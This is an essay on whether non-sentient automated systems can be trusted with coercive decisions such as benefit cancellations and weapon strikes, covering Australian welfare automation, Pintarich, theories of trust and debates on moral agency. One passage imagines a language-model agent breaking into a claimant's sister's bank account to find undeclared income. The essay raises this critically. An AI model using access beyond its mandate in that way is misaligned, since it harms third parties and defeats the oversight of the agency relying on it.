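# Coercive decisions by non-sentient automated systems: trust, moral status and human responsibility

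## What is delegated when a coercive decision is automated

Public authorities increasingly use software to help make decisions that the people affected cannot refuse, such as stopping welfare payments, assessing taxes, detaining people and selecting military targets. In *Automatic Authorities*, a philosophical account of power exercised through computing systems, Seth Lazar (2024) notes that worries about such systems predate modern machine learning. Between 1988 and 2008, Roger Clarke, Helen Nissenbaum and Danielle Citron wrote about surveillance by data, diffuse accountability and power without due process.

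The debate draws on moral and political philosophy, administrative law and the law of war. Its central question is whether something that feels nothing, and may understand nothing, should be trusted to impose force or loss on a person. The answer largely depends on what a person hands over when software takes part in such a decision.

An automated system is software that produces a decision or recommendation without a person working through the individual case. It may follow fixed rules or apply patterns learned from data. A coercive decision is a decision to impose or threaten force, confinement, a penalty or a serious loss, regardless of the affected person's consent.

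### Two cases

Australia has automated two kinds of coercive decision about welfare. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the government used automated calculation to raise debts against welfare recipients. Under a separate scheme, the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system stopped the payments of job seekers who had missed appointments or other compulsory tasks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) covers the second scheme, which is the better documented example of how a decision moves from a person to a program.

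The other case is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), such weapons act on sensor data and predefined target characteristics, so the operator may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when, or where. With a remotely piloted drone, the pilot may decide all of this. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

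The cases differ in how far a mistake can be remedied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the Australian authorities had repaid $872,963.80 to 604 people whose payments the system had unlawfully cancelled. Repayment is only a partial remedy for someone already below the poverty line who went weeks without money, but there is no equivalent remedy for a mistaken strike.

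### Coercion, authority and force

Philosophers disagree about whether both cases count as coercion. An older tradition focuses on enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces it from Aquinas to J. R. Lucas, who held in 1966 that force is used when something happens to a man that he cannot prevent despite all his efforts. His paradigm case was imprisonment. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen likewise counted detention and the confiscation of property as coercive acts.

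Robert Nozick shifted attention to threats in 1969. In a simplified form of his analysis, P coerces Q only if P credibly tells Q that a certain action by Q will have an unwelcome consequence, and Q refrains partly for that reason. By this test, a weapon that strikes without warning coerces nobody, because its victim receives no message and makes no choice. That is a reason to retain the older tradition, as Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion* does by recognising both physical coercion, which acts on the body, and volitional coercion, which arranges a person's situation so that she must act in a certain way to avoid harm.

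Withheld benefits raise a separate difficulty, because telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline. A threat would make someone worse off than the baseline, and an offer would make her better off. Nozick used two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires to happen. Kiener shows how they can conflict using Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some act. This is an offer compared with the usual course of events, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed.

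The same dispute arises over "Attend the appointment or we stop your payment." A government that regards income support as a conditional gift will call this an offer, while a claimant who believes she is owed subsistence will call it a threat. The dispute matters much less in practice once the agency cuts off someone who relies on the payment and has a legal right to it, because she suffers a serious loss without her consent whether the proposal was an offer or a threat.

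A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, perhaps rightly. Some theorists also define coercion as wrongful, so that only illegitimate proposals coerce. That definition would rule out justified coercion by an automated system, which should remain an open question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out several concepts of authority, including the power to impose duties by issuing directives. If a state with this power sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a duty to obey it even on an empty road. Imposing a duty is different from enforcing it. People generally obey a de facto authority because many of them believe it has the right to rule, but it is legitimate only if it really has that right.

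A debt notice combines all of these elements. It purports to impose on the claimant a duty to pay, and it usually warns her what will happen if she does not. If the agency then deducts the money from her next payment, it no longer needs her to obey. The weapon involves only the last element, physical force, and nobody supposes that the person in its path has a duty to obey it. Arguments about who may issue binding directives therefore apply directly to the benefits agency, but only indirectly to the weapon, through the authority of the commander who orders its use and the law that limits what he may order.

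Kiener reports that almost all theorists think coercion requires a person or group to do the coercing, since mere circumstances do not coerce. A landslide that blocks the road, for example, confines people without coercing them. If software stops a payment, either the agency is using the software to coerce the claimant, or the software has itself become the kind of thing that can coerce. Lazar's account of power allows for both possibilities. A system that applies pre-programmed rules may be only a tool of the people who installed it. But he thinks that perhaps the system itself exercises power when its behaviour comes from its own learning and it operates too fast and at too large a scale for its owners to control effectively.

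### From recommendation to decision

Recommending means proposing a conclusion that someone else may reject, deciding means settling the matter, and executing means carrying out the decision. Agencies often defend automation by saying that it only recommends or only executes. The British benefits department, for example, told the legal charity JUSTICE that it does not make automated decisions. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* records the department as saying that it automates only rules-based processing steps and that these do not replace decisions.

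The Australian payments case shows that such a description may guarantee little. Private employment service providers set most job seekers' tasks and record failures as demerit points. After enough demerits, and an assessment of whether she could meet the requirements, a job seeker enters a "Penalty Zone". The first failure in this zone costs her a week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third leads to cancellation, a four-week wait and a new application. At this stage an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, investigates whether she had a reasonable excuse.

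Until April 2022, an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse was legally required to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so the official also had to consider, in light of the person's circumstances, whether to cancel at all. Nobody changed the computer system to match, and it went on cancelling payments automatically until July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that these 985 cancellations, which affected 964 people, were unlawful.

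The official's finding about the excuse should have been one input to a decision, but it became the decision because there was no further step between the finding and the cancellation. Parliament had created a new discretion, but no one exercised it for these job seekers, and no one had decided to entrust it to software.

The official's own finding was also less independent than the formal process suggests. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second investigation found that providers gave Services Australia too little information for its assessments, and that officials overturned a high proportion of the provider decisions they reviewed. In the Penalty Zone, the system automatically suspended payments and could do so before an official had reached a finding, which made it harder for job seekers to contest a penalty. The Ombudsman recommended that they ideally have five days to respond before a suspension.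 In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the employment department (DEWR) has since committed to removing automated decision-making "where required by law" during 2026.

With the weapon, the sequence takes seconds and its parts are harder to identify. If a commander chose a particular radar station and the weapon flew to it, he can plausibly say that he decided and the weapon only carried out his decision. If he activated the weapon over an area without knowing what it would find there, he decided to permit a certain kind of attack, and the system determined who would suffer it.

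### Does a decision need a mind?

The Federal Court of Australia confronted this question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed about $1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest, which he asked the tax office to waive. After speaking by telephone with him and his accountant, an official named Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters and had the resulting letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Mr Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later maintained that it had never decided to waive the interest, and pursued most of it.

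All three judges agreed with Mr Pintarich's reading of the letter, that paying the stated sum would settle the debt, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about allowing time to pay but not about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the power to waive so much. There was therefore no decision about the interest.

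The majority offered a general description of decision-making but accepted that it might not fit every issue, so the ruling is narrower than the claim that computers cannot make decisions. They conceded that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mismatch between letter and intention "unlikely to arise very often".

Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process behind each decision was fast becoming "an artefact of the past", and that the legal concept of a decision had to keep up. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. He pointed out that court orders bind people even when they fail to express what the judge intended. He also argued that if Celantano had dictated a letter, received a garbled version from the typist and signed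 it unread, no one would let the tax office disown it. He thought it artificial for the tax office to stand by the letter's payment terms while treating the sentence about interest as having no effect. The High Court refused permission to appeal in October 2018, so the majority's ruling stood (The Tax Institute, 2018).

On the practical point, Kerr's argument is stronger. The payment cancellations were a different kind of error, but they show that an automated system can issue hundreds of outcomes that no official has considered. If the agency alone can say afterwards whether anyone had made up their mind, the people who receive its letters bear the risk of its software's errors. The majority nonetheless identified a real ambiguity. "Decision" can mean the mental act of reaching a conclusion, or an outcome that settles a matter for others. Software clearly produces decisions in the second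 sense, but using the word "decision" for those outcomes doesn't establish whether software ever reaches a conclusion.

Legislatures can avoid the difficulty by giving a computer's output legal force. Under the British social security provision headed *Use of computers*, "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" may make a benefits decision. Services Australia describes a provision of Australian social security law as allowing the Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Such clauses do not ensure that the circumstances are considered, as a discretionary decision requires.

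### Sentience, moral patients and moral agents

If a mental process matters, the next question is what kind of mind it requires. Sentience, moral patiency and moral agency are easy to confuse because a healthy adult human has all three. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A moral agent is a being that can guide its conduct by moral reasons and be held to moral requirements.

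Sentience, moral patiency and moral agency do not always occur together. A newborn baby is sentient and a moral patient, but not a moral agent. A person who has permanently lost consciousness is no longer sentient, yet many people think that doctors still owe it to her to respect her wishes, which would make her a moral patient. Others reply that the duty is owed to the person she used to be. Philosophers have had to invent an example of a moral agent without sentience, the moral zombie, which behaves exactly as a moral agent does but experiences nothing. Whether it could really be a moral agent is disputed.

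A newborn can suffer but is not qualified to impose penalties, so the capacity to suffer is not a sufficient qualification. It may still be a necessary one, but that is much harder to establish. Moral patienthood concerns what others may do to a being, and it does not follow that a being must be a moral patient to make decisions about others. Lazar also holds that the conditions for a system to exercise power are quite different from those for it to be a moral agent, let alone sentient. On his rough test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control. A system could pass this test without any grasp of right and wrong, which is a reason for concern.

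### Three kinds of system

Arguments about "the machine" often apply to one kind of software but not another. The Australian payments system and the template behind Mr Pintarich's letter both followed fixed rules. Such programs can make errors on an enormous scale, but a person with access can read the rule and see that it no longer matches the statute. Their typical weakness is that they cannot take account of anything the rule leaves out.

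A statistical scoring program instead extracts patterns from past cases and applies them to a new one, for instance to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. Vincent Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, includes "bail is denied" and "target identified and engaged" among the possible outputs of automated decision systems, and notes that when such a system involves machine learning, even experts typically will not know which pattern it has used. Opacity is therefore a serious objection to learned scores but a much weaker one to a published rule. Whether it applies to the weapon depends on whether the weapon's target profile is written down or learned.

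Language-model agents are the newest kind. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and an agent is such a model equipped to take a series of actions, such as searching records or sending a notice. Unlike a fixed rule, an agent can respond to a claimant who writes that she missed her appointment because she had been evicted. Its output can also include a paragraph of reasons rather than only a score. The complaint that machines ignore individual circumstances or give no reasons therefore no longer applies to agents in any simple form. It remains unclear whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the outcome, and whether there is any understanding behind them. Lazar already regards conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users, although talking to a user is quite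 different from cancelling her income.

### Reliable, entitled, answerable

The question of whether we can trust an automated system with coercive decisions may be about reliability, such as whether it will stop the right payments and strike only lawful targets. This is largely an empirical question, and the answer will vary with the system and the task. Reliability does not obviously require the system to feel anything.

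It may instead be a question about entitlement. Even if all 964 Australian job seekers had missed their appointments without excuse, and a careful official would have cancelled every payment, the cancellations would still have been unlawful, because the law required a judgment that no one made. Much of the philosophical disagreement is about whether there is also a moral defect, and whether it would remain if Parliament authorised the software.

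Finally, someone may be asking who answers for the decision. Mr Pintarich found that the official who sent his letter could not explain how its crucial sentence got there. Australia's *National Health Act 1953*, in AustLII's edition, addresses this problem by treating the person responsible for a computer program as having taken any administrative action the program takes. A patient or pharmacist can then name that person in a complaint, but the person may not have seen the case or be able to explain its outcome.

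## Trusting a machine and relying on it

People say that they trust a bridge, a satnav or a bank, but most philosophers who write about trust use the word more narrowly. In their sense, nobody can trust software with anything, including the decision to impose a penalty. Their discussion goes back to a 1986 paper by Annette Baier. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* explains Baier's central distinction, between trust and reliance, with a lecturer who notices that a colleague passes his door at five to twelve every day and starts treating this as his signal to leave for class. If she doesn't pass one day, he may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint, whereas he would feel betrayed if she had promised to knock and then forgot.

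Before the promise, the lecturer only relied on his colleague, meaning that he acted on the expectation that she would do something. On the standard account, trust adds an expectation of goodwill or commitment, and breaking that trust counts as betrayal. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) quotes Baier's definition of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

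### The argument against trusting software

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to artificial intelligence. He was responding to an expert group of the European Commission, which had proposed that AI systems themselves, and not only the people and organisations around them, should be trustworthy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust something, rather than merely rely on it, is to be open to betrayal by it.
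2. Only something that has goodwill, can take on commitments or can respond to our counting on it can betray us.
3. Software has none of these capacities.
4. So we can rely on software, but we cannot trust it.

Ryan reaches this conclusion by breaking trust into five components. When we trust someone, we are confident that they will do something, we believe they are competent to do it, and we are vulnerable if they fail. We may also feel betrayed if they fail, and we expect them to act from goodwill or from a sense of what they owe us. Ryan argues that AI systems can meet the first three conditions but not the last two.

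Some theorists leave out motive and treat trust as a rational prediction about behaviour. Ryan replies that this is just reliance, and borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this can still predict his behaviour, and will be disappointed if he treats them badly. But he cannot betray them, because they never believed he had better motives.

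Sentience matters to only part of Ryan's argument. He holds that if trust requires goodwill, the trusted party must be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it, and nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. If trust instead rests on what the trusted party ought to do, he objects that software is not an appropriate target of blame. That objection depends on whether software can be a moral agent, which is a separate dispute.

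Goodwill is also an odd requirement for someone who imposes penalties. Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill. A claimant likewise needs the benefits official to apply the rules fairly and to listen if she has an excuse, but she does not need him to wish her well. The version of the argument that depends most on sentience therefore fits public officials least well.

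### Can objects betray us?

Nguyen agrees that a sense of betrayal is a sign of trust but denies that only agents can betray us. He argues that one way to trust something is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope in this sense when she stops thinking about whether it will hold. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it, because he tests every step. When something we had stopped questioning fails, we feel much as we do when our own hands or memory fail, because we had made it part of how we act. Nguyen does not think that ropes deserve moral criticism, and he presents unquestioning reliance as one form of trust alongside the form that Baier described.

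If Nguyen is right, people can trust software, but that does not mean they should. An official who approves whatever the program proposes trusts it in exactly Nguyen's sense, and critics of automation worry about this kind of trust. The claimant, by contrast, has to rely on the system despite having good reason to question it, and she usually has no means of checking its decisions.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that artefacts have obligations because they have functions, so a diagnostic program ought to find tumours just as a heart ought to pump blood. They reject goodwill as too human a requirement, since we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy even though it has no will. They also doubt that Katherine Hawley's account, on which trustworthy people avoid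 leaving their commitments unfulfilled, works for software. If a program's commitments come from its design, a cancer program so badly designed that it misses the simplest tumours still keeps all its commitments.

Replying to critics in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) argue that software may even be able to betray us. They use Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His co-workers can predict the sandwiches but aren't entitled to demand them, so they can't feel betrayed when he doesn't bring any. If betrayal is failing to do what others were entitled to demand, and a program's function determines what it ought to do, then a program can betray its users.

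This reply relies on two senses of "ought". A heart that stops has failed to do what hearts ought to do, but it has not betrayed anyone. Dong-yong Choi made the related objection that having a function does not oblige a thing to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answered that the norm applies only when the thing is functioning normally in normal conditions. This narrows the norm but does not show that the program owes anyone anything.

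J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised a different problem, that YouTube's recommender system might be perfect at keeping people watching and still spread conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that such a system would be trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, just as someone who swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral norms govern how we should use the system and do not affect how trustworthy it is. By the same reasoning, a program built to recover as much money as possible could be an entirely trustworthy debt collector, and a claimant who learned this would still not know whether it would treat her justly.

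Ferrario treats trust as a measurable property of reliance, with no moral content. On his account, we trust a system highly when we can rely on it appropriately with little monitoring, or with strong confidence in its reliability. This definition is useful for experiments on how people work with software. In coercive decisions, however, the agency saves money by checking less, while claimants are harmed by the errors it then misses. An agency that measured efficiency only by its own costs would therefore check too little.

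### The institution behind the machine

Ryan proposes that we direct our trust at the organisations that build and use AI, and at the people in them. A customer relies on eBay's algorithms to work, but she trusts the company to deal with fraudulent sellers. In their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) list a similar view, that trust in AI is really trust in its designers and developers. Ryan's proposal suits public authorities well. An Australian job seeker whose payment the system unlawfully cancelled has a complaint against the agency, which had legal duties to her, not against its software.

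Someone who trusts an institution must still decide whether to rely on a particular machine. Nguyen points out that a climber with an old rope wants to know whether it will still hold after years of use, not what its manufacturer intended. He adds that the people who build machine-learning systems often do not understand how the systems work. Koskinen draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same fact in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, arguing that the kind of trust science depends on holds only between agents who can take responsibility. Scientists can therefore only rely on AI applications, and they do so blindly when the applications are opaque.

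*Of Opaque Oracles* answers Koskinen with the example of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the structure of proteins. It argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system if there are trustworthy researchers and compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in a given context. A benefits agency could try to follow this model by testing its program and publishing the results. However, while a laboratory can check a predicted structure by experiment, the agency can check its accusations only by investigating the people it accuses, which is often the work it wanted the software to save.

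Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) requires both that the technology be reliable and that the people involved be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can inflict systemic injustice even if everyone in it has perfect goodwill and every device works. The unlawful Australian cancellations come close to an example, since the program was still applying its rule as written. This is a good reason to require that an institution have, besides well-meaning staff and working tools, someone whose job is to check that the tools still do what the law allows. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, likewise concludes that we should try to make the whole social and technical setting worthy of trust, rather than just the artefact.

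### Who relies and who bears the risk

In most examples in the literature on trust, the person who trusts is also the one who will be harmed if the trust is misplaced, as when a climber trusts a rope. Coercive decisions do not have this structure. The agency chooses the program, decides how often to check it and keeps the savings. The claimant bears much of the harm from a mistake, although she did not choose the program and cannot ask for a different one. Ryan notes that people who never chose to delegate anything to AI will also be vulnerable to it, but he does not develop the point.

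The difference between trusting a machine and relying on it matters because Baier defines trust in terms of *accepted* vulnerability, and Durán and Pozzi write of a readiness to put oneself in a situation of risk. A claimant who needs the payment to eat and a person in the path of an autonomous weapon have accepted no such vulnerability, and they are exposed to the machine whether or not they trust it.

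"Can we trust it?" is therefore a misleading question, because "we" usually means the people who will use the system. The claimant's question is whether the agency is entitled to expose her to the system's errors. Ryan wants to replace talk of "trustworthy AI" with talk of "reliable AI". This may describe the agency's attitude more clearly, but it doesn't answer the claimant's question.

The difference also weakens an argument for encouraging trust. Kelp and Simion note that AI now diagnoses some cancers much better than doctors do, so patients who distrust it may miss a better diagnosis. A patient can decide for herself whether that benefit is worth the risk of a mistake. An honest claimant gains little from a fraud-detection program, except as a taxpayer, and nobody asks her whether to accept the risk.

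### What a track record shows

An agency might still justify the risk by showing that its program performs well. Some philosophers think a good record can be enough even if nobody can explain how the program works. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that we can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if we have a sound inductive basis for doing so. Ning Fan replies that their opacity rules this out, but Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Durán and Pozzi describe a similar position, computational reliabilism, in which people accept a system's opacity and look for indicators of its reliability, such as technical robustness.

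Even if Baron and Robertson are right, much depends on what the record measures. Suppose an agency pays benefits to 1,000,000 claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud. Its program flags 95% of the fraudulent claimants and 2% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

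The probability that a flagged claimant is guilty is the number of correct accusations divided by the number of all accusations:

9,500 / (9,500 + 19,800) ≈ 0.32

About 32% of the people the program accuses are guilty, and the other 68% are honest. The program accuses only a small share of honest claimants, but there are 99 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, so false accusations outnumber correct ones.

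The agency could truthfully announce that its program classifies 98% of claimants correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly, because 99% of claimants are honest. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for deciding whether to penalise someone. The program in the example flags one honest claimant in 50. For 95% of the people flagged to be guilty, with the same number of frauds caught, it could flag no more than about one honest claimant in 2,000.

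The program can still be useful. A flag raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 32%, which may be a good reason for an official to look at the file but is a very poor reason to stop the payment before anyone has looked.

### From the average to the single case

*Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) gives a reason to hesitate even if engineers improved the program until 99% of the people it accused were guilty. The paper is about AI as a source of information, not about penalties. It distinguishes reliability, a high probability of success, from safety, which requires that the outcome could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump is reliable without being safe.

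His other example is closer to an accusation. Someone who concludes from the odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she does not know that it has lost, and we would be appalled if a friend tore it up because of the odds alone. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because the newspaper takes great care over such results and could not easily have got this one wrong.

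Penalising a claimant because 99% of the people flagged are guilty is in some ways like tearing up a lottery ticket because it will almost certainly lose. The comparison is imperfect, since a flag is based on something in the claimant's file, while every ticket has the same odds. But the 99% figure describes the group, and nothing in the program's output distinguishes the one innocent person in each hundred from the rest. That requires further evidence, such as a bank record or the claimant's own explanation.

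All evidence is fallible, as a defender of automation could point out, and a court that insisted on certainty would convict nobody. A demand for safety therefore cannot be a demand for no risk at all. It more plausibly requires a procedure in which the agency, before imposing a penalty, looks for evidence that would separate this claimant from honest people who resemble her on file. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for what it produces. An agency has time to look for such support, but nobody does when a weapon strikes within seconds of finding a target.

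Pritchard thinks that language models in general fail the safety test. They usually give true answers because training has made them good at imitating experts, but they produce those answers without regard to truth and can easily fabricate a fact or a source. If so, a model that drafts debt notices could be right almost every time and still invent the overpayment in a particular letter. His evidence is stronger for open-ended questions than for narrow tasks. Occasional fabrications do not show that every correct answer could easily have been wrong, and copying a figure from a payment record may be much safer than explaining why someone owes money.

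### When conditions change

A track record also depends on the conditions in which it was built. In the example, suppose that fraud falls from 1% to 0.5% of claimants while the program's two error rates stay the same. The program now makes 4,750 correct accusations and 19,900 false ones, so only about 19% of the people it accuses are guilty. Testing its error rates would not reveal this problem.

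The error rates can change too. A new form might lead honest people to report their income differently, and people committing fraud have a reason to learn what the program looks for, just as an enemy has a reason to disguise a target. The agency may be slow to notice. If it counts every unappealed penalty as correct, the program will appear most accurate among the claimants who are least able to complain.

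Kelp and Simion's reference to "normal conditions" is helpful because it shows that a record establishes little outside the conditions that produced it. For a coercive decision, those conditions include the law. When the statute changed and the Australian program did not, the program's cancellations became unlawful.

### Skill and staying within a mandate

That case also shows that doing a task well is different from staying within one's authority. Ryan draws a similar distinction between kinds of competence, imagining a friend who promises to climb Everest with him and is morally competent to keep the promise but physically incapable of the climb. Capable software raises the opposite worry, that it may have the skill but no disposition to respect limits. Kelp and Simion assess trustworthiness task by task, so on their account a program that is trustworthy at finding fraud may not be trustworthy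 at leaving alone the records it has no right to open.

The worry is greatest with language-model agents because they choose their own steps, so their designers cannot list in advance everything they might do. Pritchard doubts that agents will escape the problems he finds in generative AI, because developers usually describe them as an extension of it.

Suppose an agency asks such an agent to find out whether a claimant has undeclared income. The agent finds a way into her sister's bank account, discovers the money there and reports it correctly. If the agency measured only how many frauds the agent found, it would count this as a success. Greater skill could make the problem worse, because the agent would find more routes of this kind. To learn whether the agent respects its mandate, the agency would have to give it tasks in which breaking the rules was the easiest way to succeed, and examine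 what it did as well as what it reported.

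## Whether moral agency requires sentience

Blaming a program for a wrongful penalty makes sense only if the program could be a moral agent. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) writes that the usual view in discussions of artificial moral agents is that moral agency requires consciousness, but rejects this view. Carissa Véliz defends the more specific claim that a moral agent must be able to feel pleasure and pain.

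### From feeling to moral agency

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether moral zombies, which would give to charity or betray people without any sympathy or guilt, could really be moral agents. She thinks today's algorithms resemble these zombies in some of their functions, so the answer should tell us something about algorithms too. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent governs its own conduct in response to moral reasons, and is morally responsible for it.
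2. Both of these require caring about things and understanding what it is to harm someone.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care about anything, or understand harm.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz considers eight meanings of "autonomy" collected by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly to find which ones matter for moral agency. She sets aside operating without help, because tornadoes do that and are not moral agents. She also sets aside authenticity, because someone who distrusts their own convictions and imitates other people is still a moral agent. She keeps only self-governance and responsiveness to reasons, which she thinks matter mainly because they make a being answerable to others.

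She thinks algorithms clearly fail this standard. A robot that offers to carry someone's groceries is following an instruction. It has no desire to spare that person's arms and no idea what aching arms feel like. A "killer robot" cannot become a pacifist after considering the consequences of its attacks.

Véliz's argument depends mostly on the claim that caring and understanding require feeling. She follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. When we think of hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and recoil. To a system that feels nothing, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She does not think a moral agent must have experienced every harm, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. On her view, a benefits official who has never gone hungry could understand what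 a cancelled payment does to a claimant, but a program could not.

Kenneth Einar Himma had already defended a broader version of this position. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), he asks whether the conditions for being accountable presuppose consciousness. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) summarise his two conditions in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. A moral agent must be capable of rational deliberation and must know moral concepts and principles well enough to recognise, for example, that stealing is wrong. Himma thinks both conditions involve consciousness. In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, he writes that the concept of deliberation "presupposes the capacity for conscious reasoning".

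Himma requires moral agents to be conscious, but Véliz also requires them to be able to feel. Formosa and colleagues describe a "philosophical Vulcan", who is conscious but has no experiences that feel good or bad. A Vulcan who consciously reasoned that stealing is wrong could meet Himma's conditions but not Véliz's. Véliz therefore needs to argue that moral agency requires feeling as well as consciousness.

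### Two kinds of consciousness

Some philosophers who say that responsibility requires consciousness mean awareness of facts rather than feeling. Neil Levy, for example, holds that we are responsible for an action only if we are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance (Caruso, 2015, *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*). On this view, an official who stops a payment without realising that the claimant is in hospital may have an excuse.

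For Levy, however, a conscious state is one that the mind broadcasts to all its subsystems. *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that this lets an agent deliberate and weigh its present intentions against its long-term values. Semler (2025) cites Levy in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* when she accepts that moral agents need *access* consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and memory. She distinguishes this from *phenomenal* consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. A zombie would have only access consciousness, but a zombie official could still read the hospital record, see why it mattered and leave the payment alone.

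King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, go further than Levy. They accept that a lack of awareness often excuses people, but deny that consciousness is necessary for responsibility.

### Must a moral agent be responsible?

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 for "mind-less morality". They reject Véliz's premise that a moral agent must be morally responsible. On their account, as Formosa and colleagues describe it, an agent interacts with its environment, operates without constant outside direction, and changes its behaviour through experience. Floridi and Sanders count such an agent as a moral agent, and call it accountable, if it is the source of moral good or evil. To be responsible, it would also need the right intentions.

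The Australian payments program probably fails even this test because its rules were fixed, but a fraud detector that adjusted itself in response to new cases might pass.

Véliz replies that we cannot identify a moral agent without also treating it as responsible. Gudmunsen disagrees with her about consciousness but agrees with her on this point. Gudmunsen also worries that anyone who lowers the standard for moral agency and then says that machines can meet it will be accused of begging the question. Christian List takes a position in between. According to Gudmunsen, List (2021) defines a moral agent as one that can judge its choices right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. For List, a responsible agent must also be well informed and in control of what it does.

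The choice of definition for "agent" matters little for coercive decisions. A program that was a moral agent only in Floridi and Sanders' sense could be the source of a wrongful penalty, but there would be no point in asking it to justify the penalty.

### Must caring be felt?

Semler accepts the demanding conception, on which a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible, but rejects the premise that caring and understanding require feeling. She imagines a team of philosophers and engineers who can give a robot any sophisticated capacity except consciousness, and asks whether they could build a moral agent. The robot would need to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. She argues that none of these requires phenomenal consciousness.

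On the standard theory of action, a person acts when her beliefs, desires and intentions cause what she does in the right way. Beliefs need not feel like anything; someone can believe for years that Switzerland is a country without noticing the belief. This is less obvious for desires, but Semler gives the example of Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard and need not feel any longing for it.

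Semler also points out that many contemporary followers of Hume define desire by its function, which is to combine with belief to produce action. A philosopher could therefore agree with Véliz that belief alone never motivates action, but deny that desire must be felt. If that is right, Hume's theory of motivation does not establish Véliz's conclusion.

The everyday examples show that some desires are unfelt, but not that a being that had never felt anything could have desires. Thea can feel pleasure and disappointment, even if she feels nothing about the marker. Semler distinguishes the *capacity* for moral agency from its *exercise* on a particular occasion, and Thea's marker seems to concern only the exercise. To show that a being without any feelings could have desires, Semler must therefore rely on the functional theory of desire, which Véliz can reject.

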